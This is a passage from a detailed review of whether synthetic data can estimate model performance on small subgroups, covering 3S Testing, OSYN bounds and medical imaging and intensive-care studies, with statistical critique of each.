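The researchers tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets, including US census records on income (Adult) and records of Covid-19 patients in Brazil. They split the data in fixed proportions: 8,400 records to train the model under test, 2,100 for the test set and 19,600 for a separate reference set. They measured how far each estimate of a subgroup's accuracy was from the model's accuracy on the reference set, and repeated this with ten different test sets. For small groups, such as racial minorities, the estimates from 3S were generally closer than those from the real test set or the model-based metrics of Miller and colleagues.

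The paper's appendix, *Can You Rely on Your Model?*, gives exact errors for a variant in which the researchers fitted the generator to the tested model's training data, which has four times as many records as the test set. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for one type of model (gradient boosting) on the five racial groups in Adult:

| Group's share | Real test records (approx.) | Real test set | Synthetic | Both combined |
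|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 9% | 190 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 60 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 20 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 20 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The synthetic records gave better estimates than the real records for the three smallest groups, but worse ones for the two largest. The real test set's errors are roughly the size expected from sampling error in groups this large, which makes the comparison believable. But when the generator is fitted to the model's training data, the model may learn a chance pattern that is absent from the population and the generator may reproduce it, making the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers acknowledge this bias and argue that the benefit of a better generator outweighs it.

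The results with a random forest in place of gradient boosting are harder to interpret. The real test set's average error for the largest group was 9.2 points. Sampling error for about 1,800 people is less than 1 point, so something else must have made the test set and the reference set disagree. The paper's main comparison also uses a random forest.

The same doubt affects the results for intersectional subgroups. For groups defined by two attributes, the average error across three types of model was 11.90 points with 3S and 20.29 with the real test set. The comparison excludes every group with fewer than 100 real test records. With 100 records, the standard error is at most 5 points and the average size of the sampling error is at most about 4, so sampling error can explain no more than a fifth of the 20.29 points. The comparison also omits the smallest groups, where a generator might help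 most, and an average error of 11.90 points would be too large to detect a 10-point failure reliably.

The size of the error depends heavily on the generator. The researchers repeated the test on Adult's racial groups with two other generators, a normalizing flow and TVAE, and every error was between 16 and 38 points. CTGAN's errors were 3 points or less for four of the groups but 17.6 for the second largest. That group has about 190 real test records, so the ordinary estimate would typically have been off by 2 or 3 points. CTGAN also scored best of the three on every measure of overall similarity to real data, so a good overall score does not rule out a large error for one group.

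Synthetic data can also be used to test a model on people similar to one individual, such as a doctor's next patient. Estimates of a random forest's performance were off by an average of 8.6 points with synthetic neighbours and 18 points with real neighbours from the test set. But the reference values were uncertain, because each came from only ten people.

### Interval coverage and very small groups

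Over 20 random splits of the data, van Breugel and colleagues compared 3S intervals from five or ten generators with intervals from the model-based metrics and with bootstrap intervals, which measure how much the accuracy varies across repeated resamples of the real test records. They found that the 3S intervals were narrower and had higher coverage, meaning that a larger share of them contained the true value, here the accuracy on the reference set.

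Bootstrap intervals are a weak baseline for small groups because they have zero width when a model gets every record right. When a model gets five out of five records right, the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%. The experiment showed that 3S intervals were better than bootstrap intervals, but it did not compare them with intervals better suited to small groups, such as Wilson intervals.

The researchers warn that synthetic data may fail when only a handful of real samples exist. When they reduced subgroups to fewer than ten test records in one experiment, the estimates were still close to the reference values, but the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide. They advise collecting more data in such cases. They also see no reason to use 3S for a subgroup that already has plenty of real records, because it adds computation without improving the estimate.

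### Smoothing without new information

It may seem impossible for a generator to improve on the records used to fit it. Once fitted, it has no further contact with the population, so its output depends only on those records, its design and random numbers. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, says that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, apply it to Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If *n* real records went into the generator, then for any number of synthetic records:

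information in the synthetic records ≤ *n* × information in one real record

They compare generating more data to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution.

This means that the variance of an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average, can't be less than 1 divided by the total information. For a subgroup's accuracy, if the tester assumes nothing about how the subgroup resembles other people, this minimum is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The ordinary measured accuracy already has this variance, so no unbiased method can do better, with or without synthetic data.

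An estimate from synthetic data can be biased and still be closer to the truth than one from the few real records. A generator that only copied the subgroup's 20 records at random would not achieve this, because with enough synthetic records the result would match the accuracy already measured on those 20 people. Bi and colleagues note that generators overfit disproportionately on underrepresented subgroups, which brings them closer to this case. A helpful generator smooths the data by giving similar people similar outcomes and applying patterns from the whole table to the subgroup. Like pooling across groups, this reduces sampling error but introduces bias if the patterns don't hold in the subgroup.

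This bias can hide the failure a tester suspects. Suppose a high level of a blood marker predicts a disease well in most patients, but patients in a rare group often have the disease when their level is low. A model that relies on the marker will miss many cases in that group. A generator fitted to 20 patients from the group and 2,080 others may learn the usual link between marker and disease and use it to label synthetic patients from the group. Because the model relies on the same link, its predictions will then match the labels and it will appear to work well.

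Huang and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a synthetic estimate into three parts:

expected squared error = sampling variance + training variance + bias²

Sampling variance comes from drawing a limited number of synthetic records, and it shrinks towards zero as the number grows. Training variance arises because other training records or random starting values would have produced a different generator. Bias is the average error across all the generators that could have been produced. Drawing more synthetic records doesn't change training variance or bias, so it can't reduce the total error below the amount these two contribute.

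The researchers observed this floor in an experiment on molecular simulations. They trained a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion. They compared estimates from its output with estimates from a much longer simulation. The error fell as they generated more data, but stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds. By then, the synthetic estimates were as accurate as estimates from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation, or 2.5 to 5 times the amount of training data. Three other types of generator did worse overall. One closely matched the distribution of individual values but not how the values were related over time. A generator of patient records could similarly match the distribution of values in every column but miss how the columns relate to the label.

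Particle physicists call this kind of gain "amplification". *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which a trained generator's output was as useful as roughly 300 real events, and generating more events brought no further improvement. According to the review *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026), researchers have repeatedly demonstrated amplification in toy examples and realistic physics data. The review also says that a generator can't capture features too fine for its training data to show, and that amplification in conditional generators is unexplored. Both points matter for 3S, which uses a conditional generator to study a small part of the data.

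### The break-even sample size

Whether synthetic records are better than real ones depends on the number of real records and the size of the generator's error. The expected squared error of the ordinary estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With plenty of synthetic records, the expected squared error of the synthetic estimate is *e*², where *e* is the generator's typical error, combining training variance and bias. The synthetic estimate is better when:

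*n* < *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

For a model with 85% accuracy in the subgroup, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1275. If the generator's typical error is 5 points, the break-even size is 0.1275/0.0025 = 51.

| Generator's typical error | Synthetic estimate is better below |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 13 real examples |
| 5 points | 51 |
| 3 points | 142 |
| 2 points | 319 |

For Adult's racial groups, real records began to outperform synthetic ones somewhere between 60 and 190 real examples, which is consistent with a typical error of about 3 points. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found that group size also determines how well synthetic tests can replace real ones for medical images.

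Generating more records does not move the break-even point. These are the figures for a generator with a typical error of 5 points, again at 85% accuracy:

| Synthetic records | Standard error from the usual formula | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

With a million records, the usual formula gives a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point, while the estimate is typically wrong by 5 points. Bi and colleagues cite work that found, in practice, that applying standard methods to synthetic data as if it were real gave biased results and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals. The million records are about as informative as 51 real ones. By the earlier power calculation, detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% takes about 113 real records.

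The break-even formula is hard to use because *e* is unknown. It also varies between subgroups, as CTGAN's errors of 0.3 to 17.6 points on Adult show, and it will probably be larger for groups that supply few training records. Measuring it directly requires a large real sample from the subgroup, which would make the generator unnecessary. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) makes this objection to amplification in general, arguing that an analyst who doesn't know the gain in advance can't use it because they can't say how precise the result is. *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (2025) presents two ways to estimate the gain without a large holdout set, but tests them only on toy data and a physics application. It has not been shown how well they would work for a rare group of patients.

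### When generators agree on a wrong answer

The 3S interval estimates the generator's error from how much several generators disagree, so it can miss errors shared by generators fitted to the same records. Suppose a model's true accuracy in a subgroup is 70% and the test set has 20 members of that subgroup. The model will get 17 or more of them right about 11% of the time by chance. If it gets 17 right, its measured accuracy is 85%, and five generators that closely reproduce those 20 records might give 84%, 85%, 85%, 85% and 86%. The 3S formulas then give an interval from 83.6% to 86.4%, far above the true 70%. A Wilson interval for 17 out of 20 runs from 64% to 95%, which includes the true value.

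Huang and colleagues trained four generators on the same data from different random starting values. They note that the differences between the four reflect the training procedure but not chance differences in which data were available. Separating the two would require generators trained on independent datasets. A tester with one small test set could approximate this by fitting each generator to a different resample of the real records, which would reveal some of the uncertainty that comes from having few records.

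Comparing several generators would not reveal a bias that they all share. If every generator applies the usual link between marker and disease to the rare group, all of them will overstate the model's accuracy, and fitting more of them will only make the wrong answer look more certain. CTGAN's average error of 17.6 points for the second-largest racial group had a reported spread of only 0.3 points, so its estimates were consistently wrong. Close agreement between generators is therefore a much weaker reason to trust a result than wide disagreement is to distrust it.

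### OSYN and a lower bound on the error rate

A mathematical guarantee would avoid the need to guess the generator's error. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSYN, which combines a small real test set with synthetic records to calculate a lower bound on a model's error rate. The true error rate should be at or above this bound with a chosen probability, about 80% in the paper's experiments. If the bound for a subgroup were higher than the model's overall error rate, it could support the hypothesis that the model fails on that subgroup. A low bound can't show that the model works well, because the true error rate could be much higher. The experiments tested OSYN on whole populations, not on subgroups.

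OSYN divides the space of possible records into cells, with one real test record *s* at the centre of each. It generates many synthetic records and assigns each one to the nearest centre. In each cell, it then keeps the synthetic records *u* with the highest values of:

*l*(*u*) − |*l*(*u*) − *l*(*s*)|

Here *l* is 1 if the model gets a record wrong and 0 otherwise. The value is 1 if the model is wrong on both records, −1 if it is wrong only on the real one, and 0 if it is right on the real one. A synthetic mistake therefore counts only if the model is also wrong on the real record at the centre of the cell.

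Let *F* be the model's error rate on the synthetic records that OSYN keeps, and let ε be the average difference in error between those records and the real ones in their cells. The bound is:

true error rate ≥ (√(*F* − ε − *B* + *D*) − √*D*)²

*B* = √(½ ln(1/δ₂) Σ *w*²)

*D* = (*a*/*g*) ln(1/δ₁)

In these formulas, *w* is the share of synthetic records in a cell, *g* is the total number of synthetic records, and *a* is the highest true error rate in any cell. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. *D* becomes negligible when there are many synthetic records, but *B* does not.

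The theorem assumes that the real records are a random sample and that the synthetic records fall into the cells in the same proportions as the real population, apart from random variation. It also requires that the model make some mistakes and that *F* be at least ε + *B*. Nobody knows the true proportions, so OSYN takes them from the generator and then moves them towards equal shares to make *B* smaller. The guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to OSYN's bounds.

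The proof also shows that the synthetic records contribute little. One of its steps is a bound with the model's error rate on the *real* records, weighted by *w*, in place of *F* − ε. That weighted error rate is never lower than *F* − ε, so a tester could get a bound at least as high by reweighting the real records and ignoring the model's mistakes on the synthetic ones. The generator's useful contribution is the weights, which can correct a test set that contains too many records of one kind.

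Hoang Thanh and colleagues stress that the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of real records, but this number still limits it indirectly, because each cell needs a real record. With *n* cells of equal weight, *B* is √(ln(1/δ₂)/(2*n*)). For δ₂ = 0.2, *B* is 4 percentage points with 500 real records and 18 points with 25. If a model were wrong for 30% of a subgroup's 25 members, the bound with equal weights would be at most 12%. The researchers recommend several hundred labelled records, which few rare subgroups have.

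They tested OSYN with eight types of model on each of three datasets, covering credit defaults, responses to a bank's marketing and the Adult census data. In all 24 cases the bound was below the true error rate, by no more than 4.5 percentage points. However, they had fitted the generator to the large reference set, which a team with scarce data would not have. The small test sets were also deliberately unrepresentative, with 300 records of the more common label and 200 of the rarer one, whereas only 12% of customers in the bank data have the rarer label.

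A further experiment on the bank data changed the records used to fit the generator. These are the results for CTGAN and a gradient boosting model whose true error rate was 9.7%:

| Records used to fit the generator | Error rate on plain synthetic data | OSYN lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Large reference set | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Model's training data | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Small test set of 500 | 48.3% | 7.8% |

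The last row is closest to testing with scarce data, and its plain synthetic estimate was wrong by almost 39 points. The unrepresentative sample explains only part of this error, since a lower bound calculated by resampling the same 500 real records was 20.8%. Fitting a generator to the small test set and using its output directly made the estimate far worse. OSYN's bound barely changed, because it excludes synthetic mistakes that have no real mistake at the centre of their cell.

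OSYN's advantage over the real records in these tests may come mostly from correcting the mix of labels. A tester who knows that 12% of customers have the rarer label could make the same correction without a generator, by weighting the real records to match. The experiments did not include this simpler method. OSYN also needs careful tuning, particularly of the parameter that controls how far the cell shares can differ from one another. With some settings, the supposed lower bound was higher than the true error rate. The researchers identified good settings by comparing the bound with the error rate on the reference set, which a team with only a small test set cannot do.

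## Medical experiments with synthetic patients from rare subgroups

Researchers at Maastricht University and VITO, a Belgian research organisation, have tested synthetic patients with three kinds of data: intensive-care records, chest CT images and chest X-rays. In each study they estimated a model's performance on subgroups from a small real sample and from a large synthetic one, then compared both estimates with the result on a large reference set. For rare subgroups, the synthetic estimate was usually closer to the reference result. The strength of this evidence depends on which real patients the generator was trained on.

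### Intensive-care records

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) used two databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC-III (38,129 patients) and eICU (113,380). Each record gives a patient's age, sex and ethnicity, with hourly heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure for the first 24 hours. The tested models predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care or stay longer than three days. The researchers combined four age bands, two sexes and four ethnic categories to form 32 intersectional subgroups.

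The researchers' generator, Enhanced TimeAutoDiff, has two parts. One neural network compresses a patient's measurements into a short numerical code and can turn codes back into measurements. A diffusion model then learns to produce new codes for a requested age band, sex, ethnicity and outcome.

For each subgroup, the researchers used 80% of the real patients as the reference set and the other 20% as the small sample. They generated as many synthetic patients as the reference set contained and calculated the model's AUC on all three sets. The error of the small-sample or synthetic estimate is its absolute difference from the AUC on the reference set. They repeated this with five random splits.

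| Data and prediction | Average error, small real sample | Average error, Enhanced TimeAutoDiff | Subgroups where Enhanced TimeAutoDiff was closer | Same, TimeDiff | Same, TimeAutoDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% | 60% | 48% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% | 52% | 44% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% | 68% | 68% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% | 56% | 72% |

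Enhanced TimeAutoDiff reduced the average error by 33% to 43%, less than the "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract. The choice of generator mattered a great deal. On the eICU data, synthetic patients from two other generators were closer to the reference than the small real sample was in only 44% to 60% of subgroups.

All twelve percentages are multiples of 4, which fits 25 subgroups better than 32. Some subgroups may have dropped out because their small samples included no deaths, and AUC needs at least one patient with each outcome. Deaths were scarce in most of the samples. In MIMIC-III, the average small sample had about 107 patients, of whom about nine died, so estimates from the real data were bound to be poor. Estimates from the synthetic data were still off by 0.081 on average, too much to detect a modest failure.

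### Why good training data can be poor test data

Most earlier work judged synthetic patient records by how useful they were for training models. Researchers trained one model on synthetic patients and another on real ones, then tested both on real patients. To judge whether the records are useful for testing, researchers need to train a single model on real patients and check whether it gets the same score on synthetic patients as on real ones.

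Ibrahim and colleagues measured both gaps for models that predict deaths in eICU. Training on patients generated by TimeDiff lowered the AUC by only 0.003, but testing on them gave an AUC that was wrong by 0.019. For TimeAutoDiff, the gaps were 0.011 and 0.039. The researchers attribute the difference to generators smoothing their training data, which keeps common patterns and averages out rare ones. A model can adapt to smoothed data during training, but a model already trained on real patients applies the rules it learned from them.

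An artificial example shows how the two gaps can differ. Suppose a blood marker averages 0 among patients who survive and 1 among those who die, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The difference between the marker values of a random patient who died and a random survivor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. If the marker is normally distributed in each group, this difference is positive 76% of the time, so a model that ranks patients by the marker has an AUC of 0.76.

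Now suppose a generator gets both averages right but halves the spread. The standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.71, and the AUC on synthetic patients rises to 0.92. A model trained on these patients still learns that a higher marker means a higher risk, so it ranks real patients correctly and its real AUC is 0.76. The synthetic patients are suitable for training this model, but testing on them overstates its AUC by 0.16.

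Experiments with photographs show a similar effect. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers on the output of 13 generators. A classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.0 scored 92.6% on further images from the same generator and 39.4% on real photographs. The paper suggests that the generated classes are easier to tell apart than the real ones.

The bias can also go the other way. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023), a classifier trained on real photographs correctly classified 96.3% of real test images, 98.7% of images from one generator and 93.5% from another. Classifiers trained on synthetic images did much worse on real ones, so the synthetic images were better for testing than for training. One possible cause is mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of example. *Augmenting Physiological Time Series Data*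 (2019), a paper on detecting sleep apnoea, explains that a model trained on real data can do well on such examples, while a model trained on such examples fails on all the missing kinds.

Ibrahim and colleagues improved TimeAutoDiff for testing by adding two penalties to its training. One uses a similarity score *k*, which is high for two similar codes and near zero for very different ones:

penalty = average *k*(real, real) + average *k*(synthetic, synthetic) − 2 × average *k*(real, synthetic)

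If real and synthetic codes have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. The other penalty grows when a small change in the generator's input causes a large change in its output. With both penalties, the error from testing on synthetic patients fell from 0.026 to 0.003 for long stays in eICU and from 0.017 to 0.006 for deaths in MIMIC-III. The training gap stayed at about 0.01.

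The researchers tried nine combinations of penalty weights and tuned them for each dataset and task. They do not describe using a separate group of patients to choose the weights, so picking the best of nine may account for some of the improvement. The results also show that the most realistic synthetic patients are not necessarily the most useful for testing. TimeDiff's patients were the hardest for a classifier to distinguish from real ones, but Enhanced TimeAutoDiff gave more accurate subgroup estimates on every task.

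### Reference patients among the training data

In the intensive-care study, both the reference sets and the small samples came from the patients used to train the generator. These patients made up 45% of the total. The researchers used another 45% to train the models under test and the remaining 10% for validation.

This gives the synthetic estimate an advantage even if no new patients are generated. Suppose a model is right for 85% of a subgroup's reference patients and 75% of its small sample. A program that only copied its training records would give an accuracy estimate of 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 75% = 83%. That is 2 points from the reference, compared with 10 for the small sample. In this design, copying always reduces the error in accuracy by 80% and should reduce the error in AUC by a similar amount. Enhanced TimeAutoDiff reduced it by 33% to 43%.

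Some synthetic patients from rare subgroups may be copies of real patients. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024) found that diffusion models of medical images reproduced some patients from their training data. It also notes that when a model has only a few examples of a kind of image, it may memorise them instead of learning the general pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues expect their penalties to discourage memorisation but acknowledge that they have not established a formal privacy guarantee.

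The design suits a hospital that has many records but can't share them. The hospital could release synthetic patients for an outside regulator to test a model on. The experiment suggests that the regulator would get a closer estimate of the model's performance from these patients than from a fifth of the real records. A tester with only that fifth could not train the same generator.

### Chest CT images

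The Maastricht group's CT study, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, used 168,694 images from 1,718 patients to test models that recognise Covid-19. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general-purpose image generator, to produce CT images from a short text giving the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. They defined ten subgroups by sex and five age bands. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a model's predictions and the true labels. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the labels.

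The first question was whether testing on synthetic images would rank the subgroups correctly from best to worst performance. Only seven subgroups had enough data for this comparison. The rank correlation with the reference set was 1.00 for the synthetic images and 0.61 for the small real test set. For recall, the share of Covid-19 images that the model finds, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.68. For a third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, the correlation for the synthetic images was only 0.43.

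A correct order is useful for deciding which subgroup to investigate, but the estimates can still be far from the true values. These are the average errors in MCC:

| Real images of the subgroup in the small test set | Error, real images | Error, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The threshold of 1,500 images amounts to about 17 patients, since the small test set had 187 patients with about 90 images each. Counted in patients, it is closer to the break-even sizes calculated earlier for 3S Testing. The smallest subgroups, such as women over 80, had fewer than 200 images, or two or three patients' worth. The real samples that synthetic images outperformed were therefore very small.

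It is also unclear how well the synthetic images represented the requested ages. A separate classifier identified the requested sex in about 85% of them but the requested age band in only 33% to 37% (guessing would give 20%). Some of these mismatches may be classifier errors. If the generator did mix up the age bands, a synthetic test would tend to understate performance differences between them.

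Results that depend on a cut-off were less reliable than those that depend only on how the model ranks images. AUC was 0.9996 on the small real test set and 0.9985 on a matching synthetic one, while MCC was 0.984 on the real set and 0.949 on the synthetic one. Lowering the cut-off for predicting Covid-19 from the default of 0.5 to 0.24, a value chosen on real validation images, nearly halved the gap in MCC. The researchers warn against choosing the cut-off on synthetic images, because that would hide the generator's errors.

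The reference set again overlapped with the generator's training data. The researchers trained the generator on 62,829 images from 644 patients. They then pooled those images with 24,969 from 289 other patients and split the pool into a reference set of 71,037 images and a small test set of 16,761. At least 46,068 of the reference images, or about 65%, came from the generator's training data, since at most 24,969 could have come from the other patients. Seven subgroups can be ranked in 5,040 different orders, so the perfect rank agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the overlap could have contributed to it.

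The paper also claims a hundredfold saving in real training data, but this leaves out the 62,829 real images used to build the generator. A model that the researchers trained first on 40,000 synthetic images and then on 585 real ones had an MCC of 0.52 in its worst subgroup, compared with 0.17 for a model trained on all 58,499 real training images. The result also depended on how the researchers used the synthetic images. When they mixed the same 40,000 with 500 real images in a single round of training, the MCC was 0.16.

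### Combinations that are absent from the data

A dataset can have no Asian men over 80 even though it includes Asian patients, men and people over 80. A generator may be able to produce the missing group by combining what it has learned about each attribute. The same researchers built CompDiff (2026) to do this for chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

RoentGen-v2, an earlier X-ray generator from *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), takes age, sex and race in the same text as the medical findings. CompDiff instead represents each attribute separately as a list of numbers. Small neural networks combine the attributes in pairs, another network combines the pairs, and the results guide the image generator alongside the medical text. CompDiff is also trained to predict age, sex and race from these representations, which keeps that information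 from being lost.

Without that last requirement, a classifier found the requested sex in only 51% of the images, no better than chance. A simpler network that combined all three attributes at once, instead of in pairs, produced images of similar quality but took longer to train.

To test unseen combinations, the researchers removed eight groups from the training data in one experiment and eight others in a second. The first eight, all with fewer than 380 training images, included Asian, Black and Hispanic patients over 80. The researchers then used a network trained on medical images to measure the distance between generated X-rays and real ones from the missing groups. Averaged over three training runs, CompDiff's images were closer to the real ones in all 16 groups than those from RoentGen-v2 or FairDiffusion, which gives some groups extra weight in training. When a network trained on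 ordinary photographs measured the distance instead, CompDiff was closest in 12 of the 16 groups, and its average advantage was no longer statistically significant.

Two radiologists, both co-authors, rated images from the 16 groups without knowing which generator had made them. They completed 96 assessments, each of three X-rays for the same patient description. The researchers secretly included a real X-ray in 12 of the assessments.

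| Source | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with the described findings (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 |

Images from CompDiff and FairDiffusion were about equally realistic, but CompDiff's matched the medical findings better. This matters for testing because an image that shows the wrong finding is mislabelled. The radiologists still chose the real X-ray as the most realistic of the three images in 11 of 12 cases. They did not rate whether the images matched the requested age, sex and race.

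Combining attributes works only if they combine in the missing group much as they do in others. If a disease looked different in Asian men over 80 than in other men, other Asian patients or other people over 80, CompDiff would have no examples to learn this from. Such effects can be large. In Gender Shades, Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than its separate results for sex and skin tone would suggest. The CompDiff paper also cautions that image features associated with race may partly reflect which hospitals patients attended and how those hospitals took X-rays. A generator can reproduce these features as if they belonged to the group.

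### An audit with a separate reference set

CompDiff's audit of rare groups used a reference set that did not overlap with the training data. The researchers retrained the generators on 31,694 X-rays. For the reference set, they used 28,174 other X-rays that neither the generators nor the classifier under test had been trained on. They estimated the classifier's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, for 27 combinations of age, sex and race.

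In the nine rarest groups, the small real test set had 6 to 47 images per group and an average error of 0.074. With synthetic X-rays, the average error fell to 0.037 using RoentGen-v2, 0.030 using FairDiffusion and 0.023 using CompDiff. In the nine most common groups, the real images gave a smaller error than CompDiff, 0.010 compared with 0.038. FairDiffusion was the most accurate in the nine groups of intermediate frequency.

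For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the 51 images in the small test set gave an AUC of 0.878, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.93. The reference value, from 211 images, was 0.783, and CompDiff's estimate was 0.777. A tester relying on the 51 real images would have overestimated the model's performance on this group.

This is the strongest evidence from the three studies, but it comes from one classifier, and the reference values are uncertain. In the rarest groups, their 95% margins of error averaged about ±0.05, which is wide enough to explain much of CompDiff's measured error and makes the small differences between the three generators hard to interpret.

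| Study | Real data used to train the generator | Reference set | Share of the reference set used in that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 45% of all patients | 80% of those same patients | all |
| Chest CT | 62,829 images | 71,037 images | at least 65% |
| CompDiff, rare groups | 31,694 X-rays | 28,174 X-rays | none |

CompDiff's generator still trained on more images of each rare group than the small test set contained. The researchers split the data so that each part had a similar demographic mix, so the training data probably included about 237 images of Asian women aged 60 to 80, compared with 51 in the test set. The classifier probably trained on the same images, which would rule them out for testing. In that case, the audit reflects the common situation in which a team has used most of its examples of a rare group for training and has few left for testing. The audit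 doesn't show what a generator could do if the small test set held the only examples of the group.

The audit also did not cover groups missing from the training data, because its generators had trained on the rare groups. The experiments with missing groups measured how closely the images resembled real ones and how useful they looked to radiologists, but not whether testing a model on them gave the right AUC. CompDiff has therefore not been tested as a replacement for a test set from such a group.

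In a separate comparison on a whole test set of 7,039 X-rays, CompDiff's estimate of the AUC was within 0.010 of the real value, averaged over eight findings. But its estimate of the underdiagnosis rate, the share of diseased patients whom the model classifies as healthy, was wrong by 9.7 percentage points. RoentGen-v2's was wrong by 23.5 points and FairDiffusion's by 28.4. These errors matter because underdiagnosis is often the failure that doctors worry about most. As with the CT images, a generator can estimate the AUC accurately and still be badly wrong about a measure that depends on a cut-off.

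RoentGen-v2 also illustrates how the same model design can produce images that are useful for training a classifier but not for testing one. In the original paper, pretraining on its images improved a classifier's performance in seven of eight groups defined by sex and race on one dataset, and in all eight on another. The Maastricht group trained a version with the same basic design, but its images were a poor substitute for real ones in measuring underdiagnosis.

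### Evidence from other researchers

Work outside the Maastricht group mostly examines how well synthetic patients resemble real ones or how useful they are for training, so it bears less directly on these results. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?* comes closest to testing a generator fitted to scarce data. It reduced the number of real patients with chronic urticaria, a skin condition, and found that the generator still performed acceptably with 25% of the original dataset. The generator was less accurate for categories with few patients, and it made more errors on variables such as the type of treatment than on numerical ones. Because a rare subgroup is itself a small category, acceptable performance on the whole dataset is little evidence that the generator represents the subgroup well.

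More data on the whole population does not necessarily solve this. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* found that synthetic patients could reproduce the accuracy of a clinical prediction model, but warns that they may fail to capture rare diseases and under-represented groups. Checks of patients' medical histories revealed inconsistencies that standard similarity measures had missed. Bi and colleagues recommend measuring a generator's quality separately for each subgroup, because an overall score can hide poor results for a minority.

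*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows that a purely synthetic test can fail badly. Its experiments used 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears and a synthetic version of each. A neural network could easily tell the real and synthetic images apart. The researchers exploited this by training a classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones. The classifier did badly on real photographs, and no test using only synthetic images would have revealed this.

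Nobody would deliberately build a medical model this way. For ordinary models trained on synthetic images, the same paper found that the error on synthetic images roughly indicated the size of the real error. However, the models in a subgroup audit have usually been trained on data from real patients, and the experiment did not test individual subgroups.

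## Test cases built from simulators, edited images and language models

A generator fitted to one hospital's records can't learn what a disease looks like in patients the hospital has never treated. When no record matches a hypothesis, SMART Testing moves on to another one. A tester who still wants to check the original hypothesis needs correctly labeled cases that match it, and can build them with knowledge from outside the dataset. Simulators supply knowledge of physics and anatomy, while image generators and language models supply what they have learned from large collections of pictures and text.

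### Simulated breasts and skin

Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray, so there is good reason to suspect that a model that reads mammograms will do worse on dense breasts, but suitable test images are scarce. In *T-SYNTH*, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) searched EMBED, a collection of more than three million breast images. Among its tomosynthesis images, which combine X-rays from several angles, they found very few abnormal scans of either dense or fatty breasts.

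Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built simulators to fill such gaps. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes how they made the M-SYNTH dataset. The user chooses the breast density, the tumour's size and density, and the radiation dose. The software builds a random three-dimensional breast of that density and flattens it, as a mammography machine would. In half of the breasts, it inserts a spiky mass near the ends of the milk ducts. It then simulates X-ray photons passing through the breast to a virtual copy of a Siemens detector, which produces the image.

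The software placed the mass, so the tester knows exactly where it is and doesn't need a radiologist to label the image. Computing one image takes about 5 minutes for a dense breast and 21 minutes for a fatty one, which is larger. The researchers simulated 1,200 breasts and imaged them at five radiation doses, which they could not ethically have done with real patients.

To see whether the images were useful for testing, the researchers trained a model on 410 real mammograms and tested it on 50 simulated ones for each combination of settings. Its AUC generally rose with the size and density of the mass and was usually lowest for dense breasts, as doctors would expect. The individual results are imprecise. If half of the 50 images contained a mass, an AUC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about ±0.12. Simulating more images would narrow the margin and would take only computing time,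 whereas a hospital would have to find more patients to get more real images.

The lower AUC for dense breasts may not come from density alone. To match the population, the researchers made denser breasts smaller and compressed them to a thinner layer, and they used a higher X-ray voltage for the two densest types. To isolate the effect of density, a tester would have to hold size, thickness and voltage constant.

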